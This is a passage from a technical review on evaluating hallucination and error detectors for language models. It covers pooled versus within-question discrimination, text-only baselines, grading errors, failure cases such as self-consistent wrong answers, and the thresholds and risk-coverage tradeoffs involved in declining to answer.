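Saving nearly half the samples and gaining 1.1% in accuracy are the same result, though the saving sounds better. Majority voting improves slowly after ten samples, so it needs many more to make up a small difference. The method can save money for a system that would otherwise sample 20 paths, but adds little accuracy to one that already samples ten.

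Two studies from 2026 also found small gains or none. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared weighted and majority voting in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model. No weighted vote beat the majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons. The two votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the others, so its overall advantage was less than one percentage point. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* tested both kinds of voting on trivia questions, with 16 samples per question. The majority vote was right 78.6% of the time, the weighted vote 79.1%, and the single most confident answer 77.8%. A perfect selector would have reached 87.2%.

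These results don't clearly contradict Taubenfeld and colleagues, because a gain of about 1% would often be too small to detect on one model and one dataset. Althoubi also found that a higher log-probability predicted a right answer when a model's reasoning mode was off, but a wrong answer when it was on. Developers should therefore test a score in the mode they will deploy, and measure the accuracy of the vote as well as discrimination.

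### Ranking up to 1,000 answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of measure in *Inside-Out* to study models' factual knowledge. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they collected the most probable answer and 1,000 random samples, and added the reference answer if the model had never produced it. Their score, K, is within-question discrimination computed for each question and then averaged, with ties counted as failures.

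One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The summed likelihood ordered three pairs correctly, the length-normalised likelihood two, P(True) five, and a linear probe on the model's hidden states all eight. P(True) gave 0.980 to both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". Counting that tie as half a correct pair would raise P(True)'s K from 0.625 to 0.69.

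The probe had the highest K for every combination of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than the next-best score's, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The researchers trained it on one right and one wrong answer per question because they feared that training on a single generated answer might teach a probe to recognise questions the model knows. They didn't test this, but the CLAP results are consistent with their concern.

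Much better ranking improved the answers only slightly. The models' most probable answers were right 21.2% of the time, majority voting reached 22.0%, and choosing the answer with the highest probe score reached 23.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%. K averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, but selection succeeds only if a right answer scores higher than every wrong one. If a question has one right answer and 99 different wrong ones, a K of 0.9 still leaves about ten wrong answers above the right one.

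Adding reference answers also changes what the test measures. In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the added answer was the only right one. In 9%, the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. This is evidence that models encode more knowledge than their answers show, which the researchers set out to test. But a deployed detector would almost never be given those answers, so its developer should also report a figure for sampled answers alone.

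### Signals across questions and within them

Studies that predict errors from hidden states often don't control for problem difficulty. Bulut reviewed results on reasoning, including probes with AUROCs above 0.9, and found that most lacked this control. One of the few exceptions compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, and some of the differences it found were as small as 0.13 standard deviations.

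*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how much the control can matter. It studies a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The model is tested on logic puzzles where it must say whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in responses that hadn't yet stated an answer.

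On the first set of puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758 across questions, while the model's token probabilities had 0.515. The probe's lead may partly reflect differences between questions, because prompt length and the number of reasoning steps in the proof, neither of which depends on the response, reached 0.686 by themselves.

This was tested in advance on a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles. Token probabilities combined with six facts about the question reached 0.681, and the probe alone reached 0.683. Combining all of them gave 0.734, which is 0.053 higher than without the probe (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). The comparison is slightly unfair to the probe, because one of the six facts was which option was correct, and a deployed detector would not have that information.

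The probe was no better than the baseline across questions, but within questions it scored the right response higher in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the information was also in the visible text. Success within questions therefore shows that a score depends usefully on the answer, but not that it depends on anything hidden inside the model.

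The result didn't clearly carry over to other settings. On grade-school mathematics problems the probe ordered 53% of 253 pairs correctly, and on a closely related model it ordered 57% of 102 pairs of logic responses correctly. Both intervals include 50%.

How much a detector's AUROC drops from pooled to within-question also depends on the dataset. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports both figures for three detectors. On TruthfulQA, HARP dropped noticeably more than the other two. On TyDiQA-GP, another question-answering dataset, each detector's pooled and within-question figures were similar.

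### How much the question's text gives away

Another control asks how well a classifier can predict errors from the question's text alone. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, call the result the Approximate Question-side Effect. They compute it in three steps:

1. Have the language model answer a set of questions, and label each answer right or wrong.
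2. Convert each question into a vector with sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters.
3. Train a classifier on those vectors to predict the labels, and measure its AUROC on held-out questions.

The encoder has no access to the language model and is too small to know many of the answers. For LLaMA-3-8B, the text-only classifier still reached AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that published AUROCs for confidence scores on realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. The two ranges aren't directly comparable because the models and datasets differ, but their overlap shows why a published 0.80 means little without a text-only result on the same questions.

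Seo and colleagues then made the shortcuts harder to use by removing question types that are easy to guess, such as yes/no questions, by testing on subject areas absent from the training data, or by doing both. The table compares two question flags, the text-only classifier and a probe on the hidden state at the start of the answer.

| Dataset | Control | Text only, before and after | Probe, before and after |
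|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | new subject areas | 0.826, 0.576 | 0.888, 0.703 |
| HotpotQA | question type | 0.684, 0.554 | 0.806, 0.732 |
| Mintaka | both | 0.667, 0.616 | 0.771, 0.728 |
| Explain | new subject areas | 0.694, 0.619 | 0.847, 0.686 |

(The paper also gives 0.701 for the text-only result on HotpotQA before the control.)

All the scores fell. The researchers subtract the text-only AUROC from the probe's to estimate how much the probe depends on information about the model. On ParaRel this gap grew from 0.062 to 0.128 after the control, but on Explain, where answers are long, it shrank from 0.153 to 0.067. The estimate is rough, because AUROCs aren't additive and the two classifiers can use overlapping information. The text-only classifier also has some information about the model, since its labels record where LLaMA-3-8B went wrong and it can learn from them which subjects that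 model is weak in.

The result also depends on which text classifier the probe is compared with. In the looped-model study, the probe scored 0.758, compared with 0.641 for word frequencies and 0.552 for a fine-tuned language model that used the same text. Another fine-tuned model, DeBERTa-v3-large, scored 0.770. A developer who tries only one weak text baseline may overestimate the probe.

A classifier based on simple features of the question can be enough to expose a flawed test. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses features such as the question's year, subject, length and keywords. If a test combines easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends, a detector can do well just by picking out "2025" in the question. The study addresses this by adding obscure questions about earlier events, which the model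 also gets wrong.

### When difficulty is useful information

Seo and colleagues call the use of question-side shortcuts "benchmark hacking". Whether that criticism is fair depends on the shortcut, because a question's difficulty can be legitimate information. If a model is often wrong about history, a system has good reason to send history questions to a stronger model or to decline them, whether the flag came from the question's text or from a hidden state.

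Some shortcuts let a detector predict faults in the answer key. For example, ParaRel lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A detector trained on such data may learn to flag every question about a person's field of work, because many correct answers are missing from the key and count as wrong. This raises the benchmark score without helping users, so it is fair to criticize detectors that rely on such shortcuts.

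Other shortcuts reflect real differences in accuracy. LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 73% of Mintaka's yes/no questions and 40% of its numerical ones. A flag based on question type would be useful for routing and abstention, though it is coarse. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that is weak in history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A flag that depends only on the subject would withhold a correct answer about Lincoln.

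Difficulty stays useful only while the questions resemble those in the training data, and they can change in two ways. First, the mix of easy and hard questions can change. If 90% of the questions in pool A came from the hard half, the scores of 0.95 and 0.05 would still be accurate, but the pooled AUROC would fall from 0.95 to about 0.84. If all of them did, it would fall to 0.5. The AUROC would fall because the questions varied less in difficulty, not because the detector had become worse.

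The second is the arrival of new subjects, which damages the scores themselves. On ParaRel, the text-only classifier's score fell from 0.826 to 0.576 on new subject areas, not far above guessing. Updating the model could do similar damage by making it good at subjects where it used to fail. The reply to Seo and colleagues therefore holds for a service with a fixed model and a steady stream of familiar questions, as long as someone checks that neither the model nor the type of question changes.

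A cruder signal than the probe may work better on new subject areas. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and used its probabilities for the first token of the answer. This method scored 0.731 on new subject areas in ParaRel, against 0.703 for the probe, and also beat the probe on the controlled versions of Mintaka and HotpotQA. It did worse than the probe on Explain, scoring 0.623 against 0.686.

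### Answers the model did not write

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but it can give the detector another shortcut if the answers come from different writers. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, using 12 open models in all. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains supplied right and wrong answers. In the other two, they report, the model writes its own response and a person or another model then labels it.

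Their control compares only the wording of the wrong answers with that of the reference answers. It needs the reference answers, so nobody could deploy it, but it shows how well wording alone separates the two. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A new probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the supplied answers, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to questions from the same dataset.

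Some methods did well on responses that the researchers classify as the model's own. On HaluBench, DRIFT and the earlier type of probe from Azaria and Mitchell both reached 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B. The wording control reached 0.77 there, so some of that performance may also come from the text. On RAGTruth, where the model answers from supplied documents, both probes did slightly worse than chance. The researchers write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on this dataset, but their table also includes scores of 0.78 and 0.39. The 0.78 came from a method that measures how much hidden states vary across ten samples.

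Good results on one dataset were a poor guide to results on another. DRIFT scored 0.725 on HaluBench when trained on HaluEval but only 0.327 when trained on MedHallu, so the MedHallu version tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A developer who uses a detector on new material can therefore do worse than with no detector.

### Grading errors

Every test described so far depends on correct labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines labels based on word overlap, using ROUGE-L with the usual cutoff of 0.3. The researchers regraded answers from two open models with GPT-4o-mini and recomputed the AUROC of several detectors. For Mistral on one set of search questions, the AUROC of perplexity, a score based on average token probability, fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure, but measured from 0.852 the drop is 31%. Some AUROC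 values rose instead, such as perplexity's for Llama on trivia questions, from 0.733 to 0.789.

Length explains part of the problem. Answers longer than 100 tokens consistently fell below the overlap threshold even when correct, so a detector could do well by spotting long answers. Repeating an answer's sentences four times, which adds no information, raised one AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964. Length also carries some real information. With the model judge's labels and a few examples in the prompt, the average length of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy.

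Three people labelled 200 answers to compare the two graders, a model judge and word overlap. The model judge's agreement score with the human labels was 0.723, compared with 0.142 for word overlap. The researchers had deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so word overlap would score higher on a random sample.

Gekhman and colleagues found that even a very accurate grader can be unusable. Wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1 in their data, so grading by exact match was 98% to 99% accurate even though it marked only 19% to 40% of the right answers as correct. Their model judge, which followed a short decision procedure for each answer, correctly marked nearly all of the right answers.

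In a within-question test, suppose a model gives seven right and three wrong answers to a question, and a perfect detector scores the right ones 1 and the wrong ones 0. If the grader marks one right answer as wrong, the test compares six "right" answers with four "wrong" ones, making 24 pairs. The detector orders 18 of them correctly and ties on six, so its measured discrimination falls from 1.0 to 0.875, counting each tie as half. If all ten answers are right and the grader rejects one, the test gains nine pairs from a question that should have contributed none.

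Cutting responses short also causes wrong labels. In the looped-model study, 60.6% of answers to mathematics problems counted as correct when the model could write at most 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the software could parse were correct. A detector trained on the first set of labels would partly predict which responses hit the token limit.

### A test protocol

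1. **Sample answers from the deployed system.** Use the same model, prompt, reasoning mode and sampling settings, and collect about ten answers per question. Don't substitute answers written by people or other models. If the system normally delivers its most probable answer, grade that one too and report its results separately.

2. **Grade by meaning and check the grader.** Have people label a sample that includes answers graded right and answers graded wrong, then weight the results by how common each group is. Look for incomplete answer keys and for responses that hit the token limit.

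3. **Split by question.** An earlier paper on the looped model reported inflated results because related items ended up in both training and test data. Compute confidence intervals by resampling questions, since answers to the same question aren't independent.

4. **Report pooled and within-question scores.** Count ties as half, and give the number of questions that had both right and wrong answers. In the looped-model study, 43 such questions gave an interval about 20 percentage points wide, so halving it would take roughly 170. Only 130 of the 1,164 puzzles in its second set supplied usable pairs. At that rate, a developer would need to start with about 1,500 questions.

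5. **Run cheap baselines on the same data.** Train one classifier on the text of the question and another on the question and answer together, and try more than one kind of text model. Also test answer length, token probabilities and the share of agreeing samples.

6. **Repeat the test on shifted questions.** Hold out whole subject areas, and remove question types that are easy to guess. If the detector will serve a new group of users, collect graded answers to their questions as well.

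7. **Measure the decision.** If the detector will choose between answers, compare its accuracy with that of a majority vote using the same number of samples. If it will withhold answers, measure how many wrong ones it removes at the intended coverage.

The combination of results shows what a detector does:

| Pooled AUROC | Within-question discrimination | Question-text baseline | Interpretation |
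|---|---|---|---|
| high | about 0.5 | about as high as the detector | It recognises kinds of questions, and a text classifier could replace it. |
| high | about 0.5 | clearly lower | It is a question flag that adds information about the model. |
| high | clearly above 0.5 | clearly lower | It distinguishes answers, and its scores are also comparable across questions. |
| near 0.5 | clearly above 0.5 | any | It can help choose between answers, but one cutoff won't work for all questions. |

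## Errors that each kind of flag misses

A detector can do well on average and still miss nearly every error of one type. Adding the other kind of flag catches some of these types of error but not others.

### The same wrong answer every time

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) describes a model that answered "baseball" in all three samples when asked what sport Masahito Noto plays. He plays football. Because the samples agree, semantic entropy is zero and the share of agreeing samples is 1. Scores based on disagreement therefore miss the error, whether they are used to flag questions or individual answers.

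Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs for telling each type of error from correct answers.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Errors that vary between samples |
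|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| That probe plus one on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from how the researchers selected the errors, since entropy is lowest when all samples agree. The drop in P(True) is more informative because the researchers didn't use that score to select the errors. Models often endorse these errors when asked to check them. The probes did better, but the only wrong answers in their training data were self-consistent errors, so a probe trained on an ordinary mix of errors may do worse.

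Estimates of how common repeated errors are depend on the definition. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B gave identical responses in all ten samples for about 12% of its errors on one reading-comprehension dataset. Darshan and colleagues require only two of three samples to agree. By that standard, repeated errors made up 59% to 77% of all errors for three models and 16% to 30% for a fourth, Dream. The same question can produce a repeated error in one model and varying errors in another.

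*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) sampled ten responses per question from models including GPT-5.4. Depending on the dataset, all ten were grouped as having the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions the models got wrong. The 99% came from financial summaries, where the grouping was probably too coarse. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492 on that dataset, but a score that used degrees of similarity between the same responses reached 0.750. Token probabilities caught some of the errors where all ten responses were grouped together, but 21% to 56% of those errors looked more certain by this measure than the typical correct case.

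Tan and colleagues found that larger models make far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. They tested Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion.

A second model can help because different models often repeat different mistakes. Of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave that answer on only 9.6%. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses this difference without needing any graded answers. A second model reads the question and the finished answer, and the score is its perplexity on the answer's T tokens, exp(−(1/T) Σ log p₂(tⱼ | question, earlier tokens)). In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B confidently dates the US entry into the Second World War to 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives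 "1942" a low probability.

On a broad multiple-choice exam (MMLU), the second model's perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. But on trivia questions with supporting text, Llama-3-8B's own perplexity did better than Qwen's (0.885 versus 0.772). A second model is unlikely to help if both models learned the same misconception.

When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, a question flag trained on graded answers may catch the error, because the success rate it learns to predict for that question is close to zero. Within-question discrimination can't show that an answer flag misses these errors, since a question with no right answers contributes no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. An operator can look for them by grading a random selection of the answers on which all samples agreed.

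### Questions with several right answers

Disagreement can also raise a false alarm, as with the earlier request to name any US president. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked 20 times to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache. It answers correctly 18 times, with ibuprofen 12 times and acetaminophen six times, so acetaminophen's share is only 0.3.

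The researchers built a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six right answers. Questions within a subject use the same templates. For example, one template asks for a person who won a certain award between two years, and a wider range of years allows more answers. The table shows accuracy and average confidence for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent.

| | One right answer | Two | Four | Six |
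|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Share of agreeing samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |

Accuracy rose by 13.7 points while agreement fell by 15.4. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, agreement fell by only 5.6 points, probably because a smaller model has fewer right answers to alternate between. A more capable model can therefore trigger more false alarms on questions with several right answers.

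P(True) fell by less than four points because it scores one answer at a time. But it was worse at ranking answers overall, with an AUROC of 0.667 on a mixture of all four types of question, compared with 0.753 for agreement. Wang and colleagues' own method adds up the model's probabilities for all the sampled answers and reached 0.767. This method is a question flag, so it can't pick out the two wrong answers among the 20 about headaches.

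The sign of this failure is withheld answers that differ from one another but are right. Questions that ask for "one" or "an example" of something are good ones to check.

### Exceptions to the usual result

In pool A, even a perfect question flag discards 25 right answers to hard questions and passes 25 wrong answers to easy ones. *HACK* (2025) found that models give many correct answers with low certainty even when they know the answer, so a general measure of certainty won't find all of these exceptions.

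An answer flag can find them, but it has to be very accurate when the success rate is extreme. Suppose it passes 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The odds that an answer it passes is right are p/(1 − p) × 0.8/0.1, where p is the success rate:

| 500 or 1,000 answers from | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Share of delivered answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard half of pool A (p = 0.05) | 20 of 25 | about 48 of 475 | 30% |
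| pool B (p = 0.6) | 480 of 600 | 40 of 400 | 92% |
| easy half of pool A (p = 0.95) | 380 of 475 | 2 or 3 of 25 | 99% |

On the hard questions, most of the answers that the answer flag passes are still wrong. On the easy ones, it catches nearly all 25 errors but also withholds 95 right answers. It helps most on pool B, where the question flag doesn't help at all.

An operator could notice this failure by grading samples of passed and withheld answers, then asking the model the same questions again and grading the new answers. If the two grades for a question often differ, the model gets the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others, and an answer flag may help.

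### Facts known separately but not combined

A model can answer a question incorrectly even when it has learned every fact the question requires. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a question about a physicist and university teacher who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". A model choosing between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein may pick Einstein because it strongly associates him with relativity.

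Scientist QA, the test set introduced in that paper, has 2,925 such questions. Each describes two similar scientists and adds a fact that rules one out. Two further questions test the model on the relevant fact about each scientist. Across eight configurations of commercial models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning got 23.9% of the main questions wrong, and in 61% of those cases it answered both factual questions correctly. No configuration answered both factual questions incorrectly in more than 5.5% of its errors.

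Such errors are hard to detect from the model alone. The researchers tested several detectors on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, and a follow-up, *When the Wrong Key Wins*, added another that removes keywords from the question. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

| Detector | Questions where the model knows both facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncertainty scores | 0.518–0.593 | 0.528–0.580 |
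| Three hidden-state detectors | 0.573–0.730 | 0.569–0.657 |
| One-sided check against the scientists' profiles | 0.717 | 0.809 |
| Contrastive check against the profiles | 0.926 | 0.987 |
| Keyword removal | 0.910 | 0.794 |

The contrastive check, which compares the two candidates, had the complete and correct profiles. A system with those profiles could include them in the prompt instead, and doing so cut errors to zero in six of the eight configurations and to at most 3.4% in the others. The check's high AUROCs therefore show how useful good evidence is, but they can't be fairly compared with those of detectors that lack it.

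The follow-up detector needs no profiles. In its example, a question describes a musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars, and the model wrongly picks Eric Clapton over Rod Stewart. The detector works in three steps:

1. Neutralise each keyword in turn and measure how much the model's preference for Clapton over Stewart changes.
2. Remove an influential keyword and repeat the measurement on the remaining ones.
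3. Give both sets of changes to a classifier trained to predict whether the original answer was right.

If "Warner Bros. Records" misled the model, removing it gives the clue about the All-Stars more influence, and the model's preference moves towards Stewart. If the original answer was right, removing the decisive clue usually leaves the model without a clear preference. The classifier was also accurate on new questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, with an AUROC of 0.931, but its AUROC on grade-school mathematics was only 0.747. The classifier requires access to the model's internals, a plausible alternative answer and many extra passes through the model.

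Models can also make these errors with high certainty. In *HACK*, this was true of 9% to 43% of errors on questions the models could otherwise answer correctly. A practical sign of such an error is that the combined answer contradicts the facts the model gives when asked for them separately. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests checking for such contradictions but does not test the idea.

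### A judge that favours its own answers

Self-verification can fail because a model rates an answer more highly when it appears to be its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models how confident they were in each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. They presented each option once as the model's reply and once as part of the user's message. Average confidence was higher when the option appeared as the model's reply, by 0.16 with P(True), 0.18 when the model gave a percentage, and 0.27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22.

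An answer could score 0.70 when presented as the user's but 0.86 when presented as the model's own, which would clear a cutoff of 0.8. The bias is easy to see on multiple-choice questions, where confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the options were presented as the model's replies, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

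Moving the answer into the user's message reduced calibration error for all six models, by an average of 0.10 to 0.26 depending on the method. This takes no extra computation, but the researchers didn't report AUROC. If the change lowers confidence in right and wrong answers equally, it makes a cutoff more meaningful without making the judge any better at telling them apart.

It may also leave some of the bias. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models answers without saying who wrote them. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about the same confidence as the correct answer. The model may simply favour answers it already rates as likely.

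Confidence also depends on how an answer is written. On trivia questions, confidence in a right answer was 0.114 higher when it was written in the dataset's reference form than in another accepted form. That is about twice the 0.056 difference in confidence between right answers and plausible wrong ones across all four datasets.

Token probabilities also depend on the surrounding text. Kim and Kang scored the same answers after a bare question and after the prompt that had originally produced them. With the original prompt, the average score rose from 0.149 to 0.732, and the average AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which was better than token probability with the bare question but worse with the original prompt. A cutoff chosen with one prompt won't carry over to another, and a sudden change in the share of flagged answers after a prompt edit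 may mean the cutoff no longer fits.

### Answers that change with the prompt

A small change to the prompt can also change the answer itself. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives the example of a medical question about a pregnant woman tested for Lyme disease. Llama-3-8B chose different treatments when the researchers shuffled the options. The instruction-tuned version always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, over amoxicillin.

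Models with similar overall accuracy can differ in how often they change their answers when the options are shuffled. On a set of medical questions, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were both right about 35% of the time, and the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across shuffles was less than half a percentage point. But Llama-2-13B-Chat changed its answer on 61% of the questions, compared with 31% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

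Ganesh and colleagues tested what four simple detectors measure, using 16 open models and three benchmarks. Average scores differed significantly (p < 0.05) between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 combinations of detector and benchmark, but between right and wrong answers in only six. They conclude that the detectors detect consistency and not correctness, though "mostly consistency" would be more accurate given those six results. The test compares averages, so it doesn't measure how well a score separates individual answers. It also covers only multiple-choice questions and older models.

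Sampling ten answers to one prompt can miss errors that depend on the wording, because a model may give one answer every time to one wording and a different answer every time to another. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes questions a model gets wrong in every equivalent wording from those it gets wrong as first asked but right in at least one other. Sampling across wordings lets a disagreement score detect the second type, but it still misses the first if the model repeats the same wrong answer.

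In Ganesh and colleagues' tests, retrieved documents reduced errors overall but made some consistent errors inconsistent, because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents. An operator can check whether wording affects the answers or the retrieved documents by running a sample of questions in several wordings and recording what changes.

### Which failures the other flag repairs

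| Situation | What fails | Does the other kind of flag help? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer every time | disagreement scores of both kinds, and often P(True) | sometimes, if it is a question flag trained on graded answers | a second model, or documents |
| Several right answers | disagreement scores of both kinds | yes, if the answer flag judges each answer separately, though it may rank answers less well overall | adding up the probabilities of all sampled answers |
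| Exception to the usual result | every question flag | yes, mainly at middling success rates | none without information about the particular answer |
| Known facts not combined | uncertainty scores and standard probes | little, because both kinds share the weakness | documents, keyword removal, or asking for the facts separately |
| Judge favours its own answers | self-verification | partly, because a question flag ignores who wrote the answer but can't say which answer is wrong | presenting the answer as the user's, or using another model as judge |
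| Answer changes with the prompt | both kinds, if tested on one wording | no | sampling across wordings, and resetting the cutoff after each prompt change |

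## Declining to answer

Whether a system should deliver an answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how bad each outcome is. Suppose a right answer has no penalty, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and declining has a penalty *a* between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, delivering it has an average penalty of 1 − *p*, which is less than *a* only when *p* > 1 − *a*. If declining is a tenth as bad as an error, the system should deliver only answers with more than a 90% chance of being right.

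Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, express the same rule as a score. A right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and declining scores 0, so answering has a positive expected score when p > τ. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, give a more general version, in which withholding a right answer and withholding a wrong one can have different penalties. The threshold is h/(g + h), where g is the gain from delivering a right answer instead of withholding it, and h is the gain from withholding a wrong answer instead of delivering it. For example, if the penalties are 0 for delivering a right answer, 1 for delivering a wrong one, 0.3 for withholding a right one and 0.1 for withholding a wrong one, then g is 0.3, h is 0.9, and the threshold is 0.75.

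The rule assumes that the score is a real probability. Developers can turn a raw score into one by fitting a calibration curve to graded answers, or they can pick the threshold with the lowest total penalty on those answers. A well-calibrated score can be useless, as the constant detector on pool B showed. Subramani and colleagues describe a poorly calibrated estimator that can still be useful. It gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one, so its calibration error is 0.25. At a threshold of 0.5 it makes every decision correctly, but at 0.9 it withholds every answer.

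### The risk-coverage curve

Each cutoff gives one combination of coverage and risk, and the risk-coverage curve shows all of them. It plots the error rate among the answers delivered against the share delivered, as answers are added from highest to lowest score. A good score puts the right answers first, so its curve stays near zero for as long as possible before rising to the model's overall error rate at full coverage.

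Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real scores with a perfect ordering, which ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If a model is right half the time, a perfect ordering gives no errors up to 50% coverage. At 80% coverage, accuracy on the answered questions is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) derives a minimum abstention rate from this limit. Let μ be the model's overall error rate, α the target error rate among delivered answers, and c the coverage, or share of answers delivered. Delivered errors make up at most αc of all answers and withheld errors at most 1 − c, so μ ≤ αc + 1 − c. The system must therefore withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its answers. A better detector can bring abstention closer to this minimum, but for a given target only a more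 accurate model can lower it. On pool A, with μ = 0.5 and a target of 5%, the minimum is 47%. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches, five open models were wrong 80% of the time on average. At that error rate, a 10% target requires withholding at least 78% of answers.

Recalibration doesn't move the curve if it keeps the answers in the same order. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, made the probabilities more accurate but left the distance from the perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced that distance because it changed the order.

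### Answers delivered from the two pools

The table applies these ideas to the two invented pools of 1,000 questions. The answer flag passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. "In series" means the answer flag checks only answers to questions that the question flag passed. The last two columns give the total penalty when the penalty for declining is 0.1 or 0.5.

| Pool and rule | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Coverage | Risk | Cost, a = 0.1 | Cost, a = 0.5 |
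|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, deliver everything | 500 | 500 | 100% | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| A, perfect question flag | 475 | 25 | 50% | 5% | 75 | 275 |
| A, answer flag | 450 | 100 | 55% | 18% | 145 | 325 |
| A, both in series | about 428 | 5 | 43% | 1% | 62 | 289 |
| B, deliver everything | 600 | 400 | 100% | 40% | 400 | 400 |
| B, answer flag | 540 | 80 | 62% | 13% | 118 | 270 |

On pool A, the question flag does better than the answer flag. Adding the answer flag in series removes 20 of the 25 remaining errors but also withholds about 47 more right answers. That is worthwhile only if the penalty for declining is less than about 0.3, because answers to easy questions that fail the answer flag are still right 70% of the time.

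On pool B, where the question flag can't help, the answer flag raises the share of delivered answers that are right from 60% to 87%. That is still below the 90% required when the penalty for declining is 0.1, so withholding every answer would give a lower total penalty, 100.

The series calculation assumes that the answer flag passes the same shares of right and wrong answers on easy questions as on all questions. Errors on easy questions may be harder to spot, so a developer should measure both shares on the questions that the question flag keeps.

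### Combining scores on real questions

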